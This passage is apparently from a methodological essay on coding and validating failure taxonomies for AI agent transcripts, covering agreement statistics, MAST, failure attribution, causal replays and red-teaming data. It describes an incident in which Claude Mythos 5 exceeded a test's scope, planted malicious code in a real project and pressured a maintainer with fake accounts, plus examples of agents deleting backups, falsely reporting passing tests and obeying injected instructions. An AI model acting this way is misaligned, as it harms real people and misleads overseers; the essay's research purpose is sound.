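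A smaller problem is that Cohen's kappa compares two coders, and MAST had three, so the team had to combine the results from different pairs. Caban objects in general to averaging Cohen's kappa over pairs who rate the same items, because this mixes differences between pairs with agreement about the items, and recommends Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. These measures fit MAST's design better, but switching would barely change the result if the three annotators used each label at similar rates. Coding 50 more transcripts would improve MAST far more.

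### From 15 transcripts to 1,642

The team also built an automated annotator from OpenAI's o1 model. Given only the definitions, it matched the human labels with a kappa of 0.58 and an accuracy of 89%. Adding worked examples from the human-labelled data raised these to 0.77 and 94%. These figures also come from the five transcripts used in the third round.

The latest version of the paper presents a dataset of 1,642 transcripts from seven systems, labelled by an automated annotator that uses the o1 model. The kappa of 0.88 measures agreement between human coders. A quick reader could easily apply it to the whole dataset, because the abstract gives it three sentences after mentioning more than 1,600 annotated transcripts. The published shares of each failure mode depend mostly on how well o1 matches the human coders' labelling.

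Other projects also compare their results with figures like these. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used MAST with its own automatic judge and cites MAST's 94% and 0.77 as reference points. It found that a human label matched the judge's main label in 35 of 40 runs. The match ranged from 10 out of 10 for two versions of its agent to 7 out of 10 for another, so agreement on one set of runs may not carry over even to a different setup in the same study. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a follow-up that has a language model write a separate taxonomy for each system, is more cautious. It accepts a taxonomy only if independent annotators apply it consistently to transcripts that weren't used to build it. Since those annotators are language models, it separately checks whether the labels match those of human experts.

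### How often papers report agreement

MAST at least reports agreement figures. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and related systems, and found that 26 (47%) reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban coded the papers, and three language models from different developers then coded them independently. The four agreed well on which measure each paper reported (alpha = 0.834), but much less on whether that measure suited the study (alpha = 0.536). The count of 26 is therefore more reliable than Caban's broader claim that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable measure, reported it incompletely or had none. The four coders' estimates of that share ranged from about 61% to 84%.

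Even the count of 26 needs adjusting. It leaves out five papers that reported only percentage agreement, which doesn't correct for chance, so 31 papers lacked a chance-corrected measure. But five of the 26, including a survey and a checklist for benchmarks, did no rating of their own. Excluding those five leaves 26 of 50 papers without a chance-corrected measure.

Neither share is an estimate for the whole field, because Caban chose the papers to cover nine topics, and a random sample could give a quite different percentage. One topic was major benchmarks with automatic scoring, where readers wouldn't expect an agreement measure. Some of these benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, grade an agent by running tests on its code. The same program gets the same grade every time, so there is no second coder to compare, and the only useful question is whether the tests check the right thing. The survey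 does show that many prominent papers give readers no way to judge how reliable their labels are.

### Agreement after reassessment

A paper that reports a kappa should also say what happened before it was calculated. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three coding models in six scaffolds on 100 software bugs and sorted the 1,100 failed runs into five types. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each labelled every failed run without seeing the other's answers. When a run came with too little evidence for a decision, the researchers added evidence and had the models assess it again. They calculated agreement only after this step. The two labelling models agreed on 784 runs (71%), with a kappa of 0.600.

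Zhao and colleagues chose runs to reassess because their evidence was thin. This is much easier to defend than reassessing only the runs on which the models disagreed, which would have inflated the figure because disagreements could become agreements but agreements couldn't change. Their kappa of 0.600 estimates how consistently the two models apply the definitions when the evidence is reasonably complete. Coders probably disagree more when evidence is thin, so anyone who applies the same five types to ordinary logs should expect a lower figure. The paper doesn't report the kappa from before the reassessment, which would have shown how much lower.

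Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two original coders, then settled the other 316 runs in fresh sessions, so it decided 29% of the final labels. These disputed runs outnumber the final totals for three of the five types, including insufficient validation (141 runs) and editing the wrong files (129). The study's largest differences would probably remain if these runs had been labeled differently. For example, with one coding model, loops and exhausted budgets made up 95% of failures in one scaffold and 32% in another. Small differences might not remain, such as the one between insufficient validation (20%) and editing the wrong files (19%) among another model's failures.

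As a final check, Sonnet 5 reexamined 48 runs on which both models had agreed, and kept 47 of the labels. This mostly shows that Sonnet 5 is consistent with its earlier judgement. Models can also agree because they share habits that people don't. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.60 on a task where people reached 0.17.

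Coders can also agree more because they read less. Potts and Sudhof had two models label conversations. The models' pooled kappa was 0.52 when they read only the conversations, 0.68 when they also read a short report on features that models had tagged beforehand, and 0.81 when they read only the report. The researchers adopted the report-only method. Both models had contributed tags to the report, so each was partly reading the other's tags. The report may have directed attention to the right features, but the higher kappa is not evidence that the labels became more accurate.

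### Should coders measure agreement at all?

O'Connor and Joffe (2020), in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, acknowledge that qualitative researchers disagree about measuring agreement between coders, but they see several benefits, such as more systematic coding and results that are easier to communicate. The company would get both. R.K. might never have written a rule about cache folders if M.T. had not labeled the transcripts differently, and a manager who hasn't read the transcripts can see which counts to treat with caution.

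McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, say that whether researchers in human–computer interaction need such measures depends on the purpose of the codes. A researcher may use codes only as a step towards a grounded theory, in which case an agreement coefficient adds little. Braun and Clarke go further for their own method, reflexive thematic analysis, arguing that high agreement shows that two people have learned to code in the same way, not that their coding is accurate.

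Both sides are right about different parts of the company's work. While R.K. was reading the first transcripts and writing memos, a kappa would have been premature, and pressure to agree might have suppressed the doubt that led to version 2 of "unsupported test claim". The company also doesn't need a kappa to list things to repair. If a transcript shows that the agent deleted `backups/`, there is a bug to fix whatever label M.T. would have chosen. The A2-Failures taxonomy can also rely on excerpts, because it claims only that certain failures occur.

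When the company counts failures, compares models or gives the codebook to an automatic detector, it is treating the labels as measurements. Other people must then be able to reproduce the labels, and the objections from reflexive research no longer apply. MAST's 14 modes are a helpful checklist even without a kappa, but a claim that one system repeats steps more often than another depends on reliable labels.

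What agreement shows also depends on who the coders are. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, distinguishes reliability within the team that wrote a codebook from reliability among outsiders who use it. Halpin argues that calculating statistics only to show reliability within the team is inappropriate and risks "creating the illusion of rigor". I think this goes slightly too far, since low agreement within the team still reveals unclear definitions. But high agreement may depend on hours of conversation that the codebook doesn't record. If the company publishes its taxonomy, the convincing test is whether outsiders can use it with only the codebook.

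### What to disclose

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) does much of this well. After training on separate material, its second annotator coded 150 failures, 50 steps without failures and 80 records from published papers, without seeing the earlier labels or any model's suggestions. The paper reports agreement between people separately from agreement between a person and a language model, and describes the latter as auxiliary evidence. It also states that agreement on a sample of the literature records doesn't mean people have fully checked all 397 literature labels.

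The company could disclose its own check in a few lines:

> R.K. and M.T. each coded the same 100 transcripts, one per bug, drawn at random from runs that contain a delete command. They used codebook version 4, which R.K. wrote and M.T. had not seen before. Neither had read these transcripts before or saw the other's labels while coding, and no language model suggested any labels. For deletion outside the task, both coders marked 3 transcripts yes and 91 no, and each coder alone marked 3 more yes (kappa 0.47, 95% interval 0.1 to 0.8). For unsupported test claims, both marked 47 yes and 47 no, and each alone marked 3 more yes (kappa 0.88, 95% interval 0.79 to 0.97). We calculated these figures before the coders discussed their 12 disagreements. The final labels include the changes they agreed on afterwards.

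The four counts for each code are worth the extra space because a reader who distrusts kappa can calculate any of the other measures from them.

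## How can one tell whether the categories are the right ones?

R.K. and M.T. agree well on which transcripts contain an unsupported test claim, but the category could still be a poor one. Two coders would agree even better on "final message longer than 200 words", but the company would learn nothing from that category about why its agent goes wrong.

According to Caban, measurement researchers want more from a measure than agreement. It should also cover everything it is meant to measure, relate to some outside criterion, and correlate with related measures but not with unrelated ones. For a failure taxonomy, these requirements become tests of coverage, prediction and distinctness. Engineers would add a repair test, fixing the supposed cause to see whether the failure stops.

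| Test | The company's codebook passes if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coders put two or three failures from 100 transcripts of a new agent under "other" | They put fifteen there, or squeeze new failures into old codes |
| Distinctness | Each code often occurs without the others, and coders rarely swap them | Two codes nearly always mark the same message |
| Prediction | On the same bug, patches with an unsupported test claim turn out wrong more often than patches without one | Both kinds of patch turn out wrong equally often |
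| Repair | Installing `pytest` removes the false claims that followed a missing command | The agent now has a working test command and claims untested success as often as before |

### Coverage and overlap

MAST's kappa of 0.79 on unseen systems shows that people can recognise its failure modes in those systems. To show how well the modes cover the failures, one also needs to count the failures that fit none of them.

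Some gaps are deliberate. In one transcript that Cemri and colleagues studied, two agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs from a playlist, although a single request could have fetched them all. MAST has no code for this because the team removed inefficiency from the taxonomy to concentrate on correctness. A company that pays for every word its agents produce would consider that a serious omission, so the test only makes sense if the taxonomy's scope is stated.

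To check whether MAST's categories are distinct, Cemri and colleagues calculated how often they occur together. The correlations between the three broad categories are low, from 0.17 to 0.32. Between single failure modes they reach 0.63, the value for "loss of conversation history" and "conversation reset", which MAST places in different categories. One of these may lead to the other, or coders may be using two names for one event. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, but step numbers can help. If coders repeatedly assign two codes to the same step, the codes probably need merging or a rule to separate them. If one code regularly comes a few steps before the other, both are worth keeping.

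A low correlation doesn't prove much either. If two codes mean the same thing and each coder picks one at random, the codes will almost never appear together in one coder's labels. The problem would show up only when someone compared two coders' labels and found them using the codes interchangeably.

### Do the categories predict anything?

Lu and colleagues built AutoTraceGT, a system in which language models write the codebook, and used the finished codes to predict which runs would fail. These predictions were better than those language models made directly, with or without worked examples. This is decent evidence that the categories contain information about outcomes, but a codebook can also pass this test with codes that nearly restate the failure, such as "gives up before finishing".

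The company therefore needs an outcome that its coders don't see, such as the result of the hidden tests. It should also compare attempts at the same bug, since hard bugs may produce both more false claims and more wrong patches. If 28% of patches with an unsupported claim fail the hidden tests, compared with 15% of the others, the category passes this check.

The category "deletion outside the task" might not predict hidden test results at all, because an agent can write a perfect patch and still destroy the backups. That wouldn't be evidence against the category, because the relevant outcome is lost data. The company should therefore check whether someone later had to restore files.

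### Why causes are hard to read off a transcript

A transcript shows the symptoms of a failure, but the cause has to be inferred. Claiming that a broken test command caused the failure means making a claim about what the agent would have done if the command had worked, which the transcript doesn't record.

Failures with different causes can look much the same. Cemri and colleagues give the example of an agent that acts without a piece of information. Another agent may have withheld it, the agent may have ignored it, or it may have got lost in a very long context. *ProbeAgent* describes two failures that look different but have the same explanation. One agent analyses data without exporting the CSV file, and another queries a database without exporting the JSON file. Both finished the computation but failed to deliver the output. *ProbeAgent* uses such explanations to write new tests, which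 is good practice because it checks whether an explanation predicts failures on tasks nobody has tried.

Visible mistakes are also often harmless. *VERSE* (2026) injected single faults into 297 solved runs and replayed them, 3,868 times in total. Only 35.7% of the injections turned success into failure. Faults in tool calls, logic and edits did so in 44–50% of cases, compared with 6.7% for faults in context. A coder who blames a failed run on an odd step may well be choosing a step the agent would have recovered from.

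### Finding the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a formal problem, which they call failure attribution. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent *i* made at step *t*, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the run with that action corrected. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause.

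The definition becomes unclear when a run contains two mistakes that are each enough to make it fail. Say the agent edits the wrong file and later deletes a folder that the program needs. Correcting only one mistake doesn't save the run, so neither is decisive. Zhang and colleagues let the later actions adjust "to ensure correctness", which could repair the deletion too. In that case, the edit would be recorded as the cause and the deletion would be left out of the analysis.

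Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels, which they then settled by discussion. They judged what a correction would have achieved without rerunning the systems. GPT-4o then tried to find the agent and step responsible for each failure in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it and choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The ranges below cover trials in which GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the task and trials in which it was not.

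| Accuracy (%) | Agent, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, generated systems | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log | 51.1–54.3 | 53.4–55.2 | 12.5–13.5 | 3.5–5.3 |
| Step by step | 26.0–35.2 | 32.8–34.5 | 15.3–25.5 | 7.0–8.8 |
| Halving | 30.1–44.1 | 36.2–51.7 | 16.6–24.0 | 6.9 |

The paper's main accuracy figures, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, are averages across the four settings. The first came from reading the whole log and the second from going step by step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero with every method. The totals were more reliable. In the hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. A chart of which component fails most may therefore be usable even if many of the individual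 verdicts behind it are wrong.

Results have improved since. *FALAT* (2026), which searches a log by following the dependencies between steps, finds the right step in 46.0% of the failures from generated systems and 29.1% of those from the hand-built one. Claude Sonnet 4 without that search reaches 38.8% and 18.9%. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports 56–59% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 on a newer set of errors planted in the runs of a text-game agent. On another set, of failures that agents had produced on their own, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both found the first faulty turn in 54.5% of cases. The datasets differ, so these figures don't show a trend, but models still often misidentify the cause of a failure.

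Some higher scores overstate how well a model finds errors. The newer planted errors come from Who&When Pro, which, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, injects an error into a successful run and keeps the case only if the run then fails. This gives much firmer labels than expert opinion, but Xu and Gao found that the injection leaves detectable traces. A simple word-counting classifier that read each step in isolation, without seeing the task, picked the faulty step in all 311 text-game runs. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error. Xu and Gao trained models on these labels that scored almost 100%, but those models lost 31 to 99 points when plausible reasoning was added after the faulty step. Models without that training lost at most 9. If the company plants false test claims in old transcripts to train a detector, it should test the detector on claims that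 the agent made unprompted.

### What the ChatDev repairs show

Cemri and colleagues also tried repairs. In some transcripts of ChatDev, the simulated software company, the product chief had ended discussions with the chief executive too early. The researchers rewrote the role prompts so that only the superior agent could end a conversation, and told the tester to look for edge cases. Separately, they changed the workflow so that the agents kept revising their work until the technology chief confirmed that they had dealt with every review or the process reached a limit.

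Of 32 programming tasks, ChatDev originally solved 8 (25.0%). It solved 11 (34.4%) with the new prompts and 13 (40.6%) with the new workflow. The paper gives no margin of error for these figures. Even if ChatDev still solved all of the original 8 tasks each time, three changed results would all go in the same direction by luck one time in four, and five would one time in 16. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the success rate rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new prompts and 91.5% with the new workflow.

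The changes probably did help. This is more believable because Cemri and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with another system, AG2, six times on 200 maths exercises. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt with a verification section raised accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while a new division of roles made no significant difference. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy by more than four points.

The repairs are weak evidence that MAST's categories are right. The new ChatDev prompts changed both the hierarchy and the testing, which fall under different categories, so the gain can't be credited to either. The new workflow gave the agents more attempts, which can help whatever the original fault was. Cemri and colleagues counted failure modes before and after the repairs, using their automated annotator, and report decreases across the different modes. But any improvement would probably produce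 a general decline, while a repair that removes one particular cause should reduce its own category much more than the rest. In both systems, the new structure also reduced the counts more than the new prompt did, although on AG2 the prompt gave slightly or clearly better accuracy, depending on the model.

A more convincing experiment pairs each repair with a failure it should not affect. Suppose the company picks tasks where `pytest` is missing and the disk is full, and reruns them 100 times under each condition:

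| Condition | Runs with an unsupported test claim | Runs in which the agent deletes backups |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 60 | 12 |
| `pytest` installed | 14 | 11 |
| Disk space added | 58 | 0 |

In these invented results, each repair removes its own failure and barely affects the other. The 14 remaining claims need another explanation. If both columns had fallen in both rows, the agent would have improved, but the company would have no evidence about whether its diagnosis was right. The choice of tasks also matters. On ordinary tasks, the agent deletes files in only 0.2% of runs, so even an unrepaired agent would complete 500 runs without a deletion more than a third of the time.

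### Internal modules or observable behaviour

Some taxonomies classify failures by their diagnosed cause. *AgentDebug* (Zhu et al., 2025) introduces AgentErrorTaxonomy, which sorts failures by the part of the agent that went wrong: memory, reflection, planning, action, or the surrounding system. These categories are attractive because developers can see which part to work on.

In the login run from the company's collection, the agent called `pytest`, got `command not found`, and reported that all tests passed. It may have lost track of the result (memory), misjudged its own progress (reflection), or never planned for a missing tool (planning). The transcript is consistent with all three explanations, but a coder can use it to verify the label "unsupported test claim". If the agent has a separate memory store, the company can inspect its contents, or replace it and rerun the task. But the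 labels "memory" and "planning" are guesses about how the model works if they only name processes inside a single language model.

Some failures also don't fit clearly into one module. Lu and colleagues made a separate category for agents that announce a change of plan and never carry it out, a failure that could belong to planning or to action. They found that the label "inefficient plan" was too broad, because it covered kinds of inefficiency that need different remedies.

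A coder can name some causes without looking inside the model. *Diagnosing with Insights* has a code for missing information in the model's input, which a coder can check by reading the input. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reviewed 263 failures using the agent's messages, the changed files and the results of running the code. One cause it lists is that the agent wrote the required logic but the program's real interface never calls it. It gave each failure one primary label, for the earliest mistake the evidence supported, and used secondary labels for problems with validation or repair.

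Two sound taxonomies of the same transcripts can therefore differ. The company's repair team might sort failures by component, and its customer-service team by harm to the customer. The login run would then be under "environment" in one list and "misleading report" in the other. But if the teams disagree about whether a test ran, one of them is wrong. A grouping may also fail the tests above, as the component list would if it didn't lead to repairs that work.

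### Stated reasoning as evidence

A coder looking for a failure's cause will naturally turn to the model's written reasoning. If the agent writes "the backups are probably old, I'll remove them", the coder will be tempted to record a mistaken belief about the backups as the cause.

Language models that do the coding rely heavily on the reasoning written in transcripts. When Xu and Gao removed the reasoning from the text-game runs, the three models' accuracy dropped by 42 to 46 points, to between about 11% and 15%. Part of the drop occurred because the dataset's planted errors show mostly in the reasoning. Still, a method that depends on this text would stop working if future models wrote down less of their reasoning. Coders might then be unable to apply a code such as "forgets that the command failed", though they could still apply "claims tests passed without a result".

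Even when a transcript includes the model's reasoning, that reasoning can mislead, and an incident at UK AISI is unusually good evidence of this. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The explanation in its reasoning was that the people involved were part of a simulation. A coder could have accepted that explanation and filed the run under "mistakes real people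 for simulated ones" without looking further.

### Replaying a run with one fact changed

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by rebuilding the situation in a simulated environment and letting the model act in it again. As before, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. When questioned directly, it frequently attacked even in situations where it answered that an attack would harm real people. It should have held back in those situations if the belief in a simulation had driven the attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

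One weakness of the replay is that the people in it really were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct there even if its justifications were not. Its answers to direct questions suggest that it did not consistently believe this, though those answers may not reflect what guides its actions in the task. On balance, the stated belief looks more like a justification for the behaviour than a cause of it. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

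A replay can also test a stated belief by changing the fact it concerns. In the export run, the agent deleted `backups/` to free disk space. The company restores the files as they were just before the deletion, gives the model the same record up to that point, changes one fact and lets the run continue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls the general approach differential testing and recommends it because a fault in the test setup can otherwise be mistaken for a model failure. Since the agent won't do the same thing every time, the company needs perhaps 20 replays of each version, including the unchanged one.

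Suppose the agent deletes the folder in 12 of the 20 unchanged replays and in none of the 20 with free disk space. The full disk is then a real condition of the failure. Suppose also that in 20 more replays, a note in the folder warns that it holds the only copy of the customer's data, and the agent reads the note and still deletes the folder in 11. R.K. can then record "disk full" beside the code, but should leave out "believed the backups were old", even if the agent gave that as its reason.

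## What changes when the transcripts come from red-teaming?

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, usually so that its developers can fix weaknesses before someone exploits them. Suppose the company asks testers to attack its coding agent, and the agent deletes files outside the task in 40 of their 100 sessions, compared with 0.2% of ordinary customer runs. Both rates can be accurate because only the testers were trying to get files deleted.

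### Why attacks don't give failure rates

In red-teaming, attackers choose the cases, and a few attackers may produce most of the transcripts. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 conversations in which 324 crowdworkers tried to make Anthropic's language models say harmful things. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template and changed a word or two each time, which made sense because Anthropic mostly paid them per batch of conversations. A weakness that is easy to attack with a template can therefore be common in a dataset even if ordinary users rarely encounter it.

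Attackers also copy methods that work. One interviewee in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) described a community of perhaps a dozen active members who adopted each other's ideas. A hundred similar transcripts may therefore record one discovery, and the company should treat them much like repeated occurrences of one bug.

Attackers tend to stop once they succeed, so their success rate depends on how many times they are willing to try. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, someone who allows up to 50 attempts will succeed about 40% of the time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound for reasons like this. One study may report results from single attempts and another the best result from many attempts. Studies also differ in which harmful requests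 they include and what they count as success.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and concluded that the instructions given to testers limit which harms an exercise can find. Some instructions asked for bad behaviour in general, while others named a single risk.

Red-team attacks can be very different from the conversations that ordinary users report as problems. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) sorted samples of red-team attacks and of conversations flagged by real users into 20 themes. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of the sample from Ganguli and colleagues' dataset but 0.4% of the flagged conversations. Advice and recommendations made up 0.5% of that red-team sample and 30% of the flagged conversations. Flagged conversations aren't a random sample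 of use either, but a taxonomy built only from those attacks would have almost no examples of the theme that users flagged most often.

A single red-team transcript can still prove that a failure is possible. If the company runs the same attacks, with the same number of attempts, against two versions of its agent, it can also fairly compare how well they resist those attacks.

### Aim, tactic, failure and harm

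Red-team taxonomies often put four different things into one list: what the attacker wanted, how the attacker tried to get it, what the model did wrong, and what damage followed.

In an invented test, a user asks the coding agent to fix a tax bug, and a tester wants it to also delete the folder `archive/2023`. The tester uses indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads while it works. The agent fixes the bug and deletes the folder, which held only dummy files. The table compares this run with a repeat in which a permission error blocked the deletion, and with the earlier export run, which had no attacker.

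| | Test run | Test run, deletion blocked | Export run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Get files deleted | Get files deleted | None |
| Tactic | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | None |
| Model's failure | Deletion outside the task | Attempted deletion | Deletion outside the task |
| Resulting harm | None | None | Lost backups |

If the company filed the test runs under "prompt injection" and the export run under "data loss", it would miss that the agent did the same thing in two of these runs. It might then buy a filter for hidden instructions, which would do nothing about the export run. The test also reveals a gap in the codebook. The definition of "deletion outside the task" excludes deletions that "the instruction" required, and a coder could argue that the hidden instruction required this one. The next version should say "the user's instruction" instead.

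Coders often can't tell from a transcript what the tester was aiming for, so testers should write down their aim before they start, as Ganguli and colleagues had their crowdworkers do. Inie and colleagues usefully distinguish harms by whether the user was seeking harmful content and whether it affects the user or somebody else. For example, a user who asks for phone scam ideas is seeking content that will hurt others. If a user describes personal problems and the model suggests self-harm, the user is at risk from content they didn't seek.

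*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) publishes a codebook for classifying 284 attacks on AI agents. Each attack gets one main class, based on the mechanism that makes it work, and separate fields record the attacker's objective, the abused capability and the impact. Coders worked independently, and a resolver then settled their differences. Each field needs its own rules and its own agreement figure, because coders may agree on how an attack works but disagree about what the attacker wanted.

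### What counts as a successful attack

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let the crowdworkers decide what counted. Each worker rated how successful their attack was from 0 to 4, and three reviewers later rated 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale. Agreement among the four raters (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker, who may have been judging the result against a private aim. Judging some conversations also required knowledge of chemistry or weapons that the raters may not have had.

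Those models are long out of date, but researchers still disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automatic evaluators from this literature on the same 1,040 responses, half from each of two models, and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator rated the first model more vulnerable and another the second, while a human annotator found little difference.

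All eight evaluators gave the same verdict on 89% of the responses, but nearly all of those were failed attacks. The disputed 11% contained 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator counted as successes. Pooled agreement would hide how often the evaluators disagreed about successes, as it did for the company's rare deletions.

Some of the conflict came from mixing the model's failure with the harm. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates, which two evaluators flagged as violent and two others treated as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish between complying with a harmful request and producing something that could cause harm. In a four-part codebook, compliance belongs under the model's failure and the likely consequence under harm, so a coder can record both that the model complied and that nobody would believe the story.

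Refusals need similar care, because a coder who stops reading at the refusal can miss a later failure. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) describes responses in which a model declined to help and then supplied other harmful content.

### Asking the attackers

When transcripts come from red-teaming, researchers can ask the attackers what they meant, which they can't do with an agent. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 attackers in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They started with the people most active in online discussions and asked each for further names. Open coding produced 265 tags, which they grouped into 16 categories and then developed into a grounded theory.

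In that theory, red-teaming is a manual, non-malicious search for a model's limits. It depends on a community and a willingness to mix things together and see what happens. Most participants attacked models out of curiosity or for fun, and some out of concern about harm. The study sorts their methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Most participants kept no orderly record of their prompts or results, so a collection of the attacks they shared would leave out many of their failures.

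Inie and colleagues write that their categories were saturated after 28 interviews. That is plausible for this community, but its members recommended one another and borrowed each other's ideas, so their answers would start to repeat. People with criminal aims were also unlikely to volunteer. The list of techniques is best used as a starting point for coding tactics, and it can't show how often each one works. A later study, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), drew 21 codes with 47 sub-codes from 22 interviews about how people define and practise red-teaming.

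### Experts' lists and transcripts

Microsoft's AI red team relied on experts for its 2025 taxonomy of failures in agentic systems. According to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team catalogued failures from attacks on the company's own agents, had colleagues across the company vet the list, and interviewed outside practitioners. It classified failures as security or safety failures, and as new to agents or already known from other AI systems. The team gave no agreement figures.

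The whitepaper *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) lists 27 failure modes. The list mixes attacks (memory poisoning), model failures (hallucination), design faults (incorrect permissions) and harms (loss of organisational knowledge). Knowledge loss also appears in a separate list of effects. This mixing causes few problems when engineers use the list as a reminder of what to guard against. But if an attacker poisons an agent's memory and the agent then leaks data, two people coding the transcript could choose different entries and both be right.

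A year later, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) called the first version "largely forward-looking" and added seven categories. Twelve months of attacks on deployed agents had confirmed some predictions and falsified others. One addition is goal hijacking. Microsoft explained that the original taxonomy had not clearly separated how an attacker compromises an agent from the aim of redirecting it.

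Categories derived from transcripts can't include attacks that nobody tried. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that involved writing code, although their models had learned some Python. In informal testing, they also found that role-play attacks worked, but the dataset contained none. They drew 20 topic tags from published taxonomies, moderation guidelines and the 100 most harmful conversations, yet reviewers tagging the conversations still often needed "other". Experts can name a risk before the first incident, but transcripts are needed to show whether it occurs and how someone labeling transcripts would recognize it.

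A taxonomy built from red-team transcripts, with a public codebook and an agreement figure for each code, would be more useful than the nearest examples from 2026. *Agents of Chaos* covers attacks, but it draws on 98 publications and reports, which probably describe an attacker's aim more clearly than a raw transcript would. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) has 12 failure modes with coding criteria, and two authors who independently coded 139 incidents reached kappas of 0.74 to 0.93, but its sources are reports of incidents with deployed agents rather than transcripts. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) uses transcripts, and its three experts reached agreement of 0.85 in the fifth round of refining the categories, but the agents were doing research and nobody was attacking them.

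### When informed people disagree about harm

Coders can check whether an agent deleted a folder, but careful people with the same facts may disagree about whether a joke demeans a religious group.

In 8,360 conversations for Google DeepMind's STAR study, testers tried to make a model break one rule of a safety policy. If an attack concerned hate speech or stereotypes about a group, members of that group normally judged it. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person with the same kind of expertise or background read both explanations and added a rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings.

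Some conversations also went to annotators outside the targeted group. Group members judged that the model broke the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The two sets of annotators mostly read different conversations, which may explain part of the gap. But in their written reasons, group members also objected more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes.

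Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50, too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. Some of the disagreement came from questions the instructions left unclear, such as whether a fictional story containing a stereotype breaks the rule. The policy's owner can settle that in a sentence. A tighter rule on indirect references would also raise agreement, but that might be because group members would have to ignore something they had correctly noticed.

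Several authors therefore want to preserve disagreement. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that majority votes silence minority views, and that pursuing high agreement scores encourages researchers to remove coders who disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) warns that models trained on majority labels would not learn that certain groups consider some content harmful. Weidinger and colleagues, however, argue that red-teaming has to produce clear safety recommendations, which is why they added an arbitrator.

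The company can keep every label and state how it turns them into a decision. Suppose five people judge a conversation, and the two who belong to the targeted group call it harmful while the other three don't. A majority vote records "harmless" and hides the fact that the split followed group membership. Counting any objection would record "harmful", but the number of conversations recorded as harmful would then tend to rise whenever the company hired another coder. Reporting the share of each group that objected avoids both problems. When the company decides what to repair, it should probably give the affected group more weight.

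Annotators sometimes disagree only because one of them lacks knowledge. In the study of harmful content in harmless tasks, one of the two annotators didn't know certain obscure offensive terms, which an explanation can fix. The two also agreed to label ambiguous statements as non-harmful. The rule is defensible, but it lowers the count of harmful texts, so readers need to know about it.

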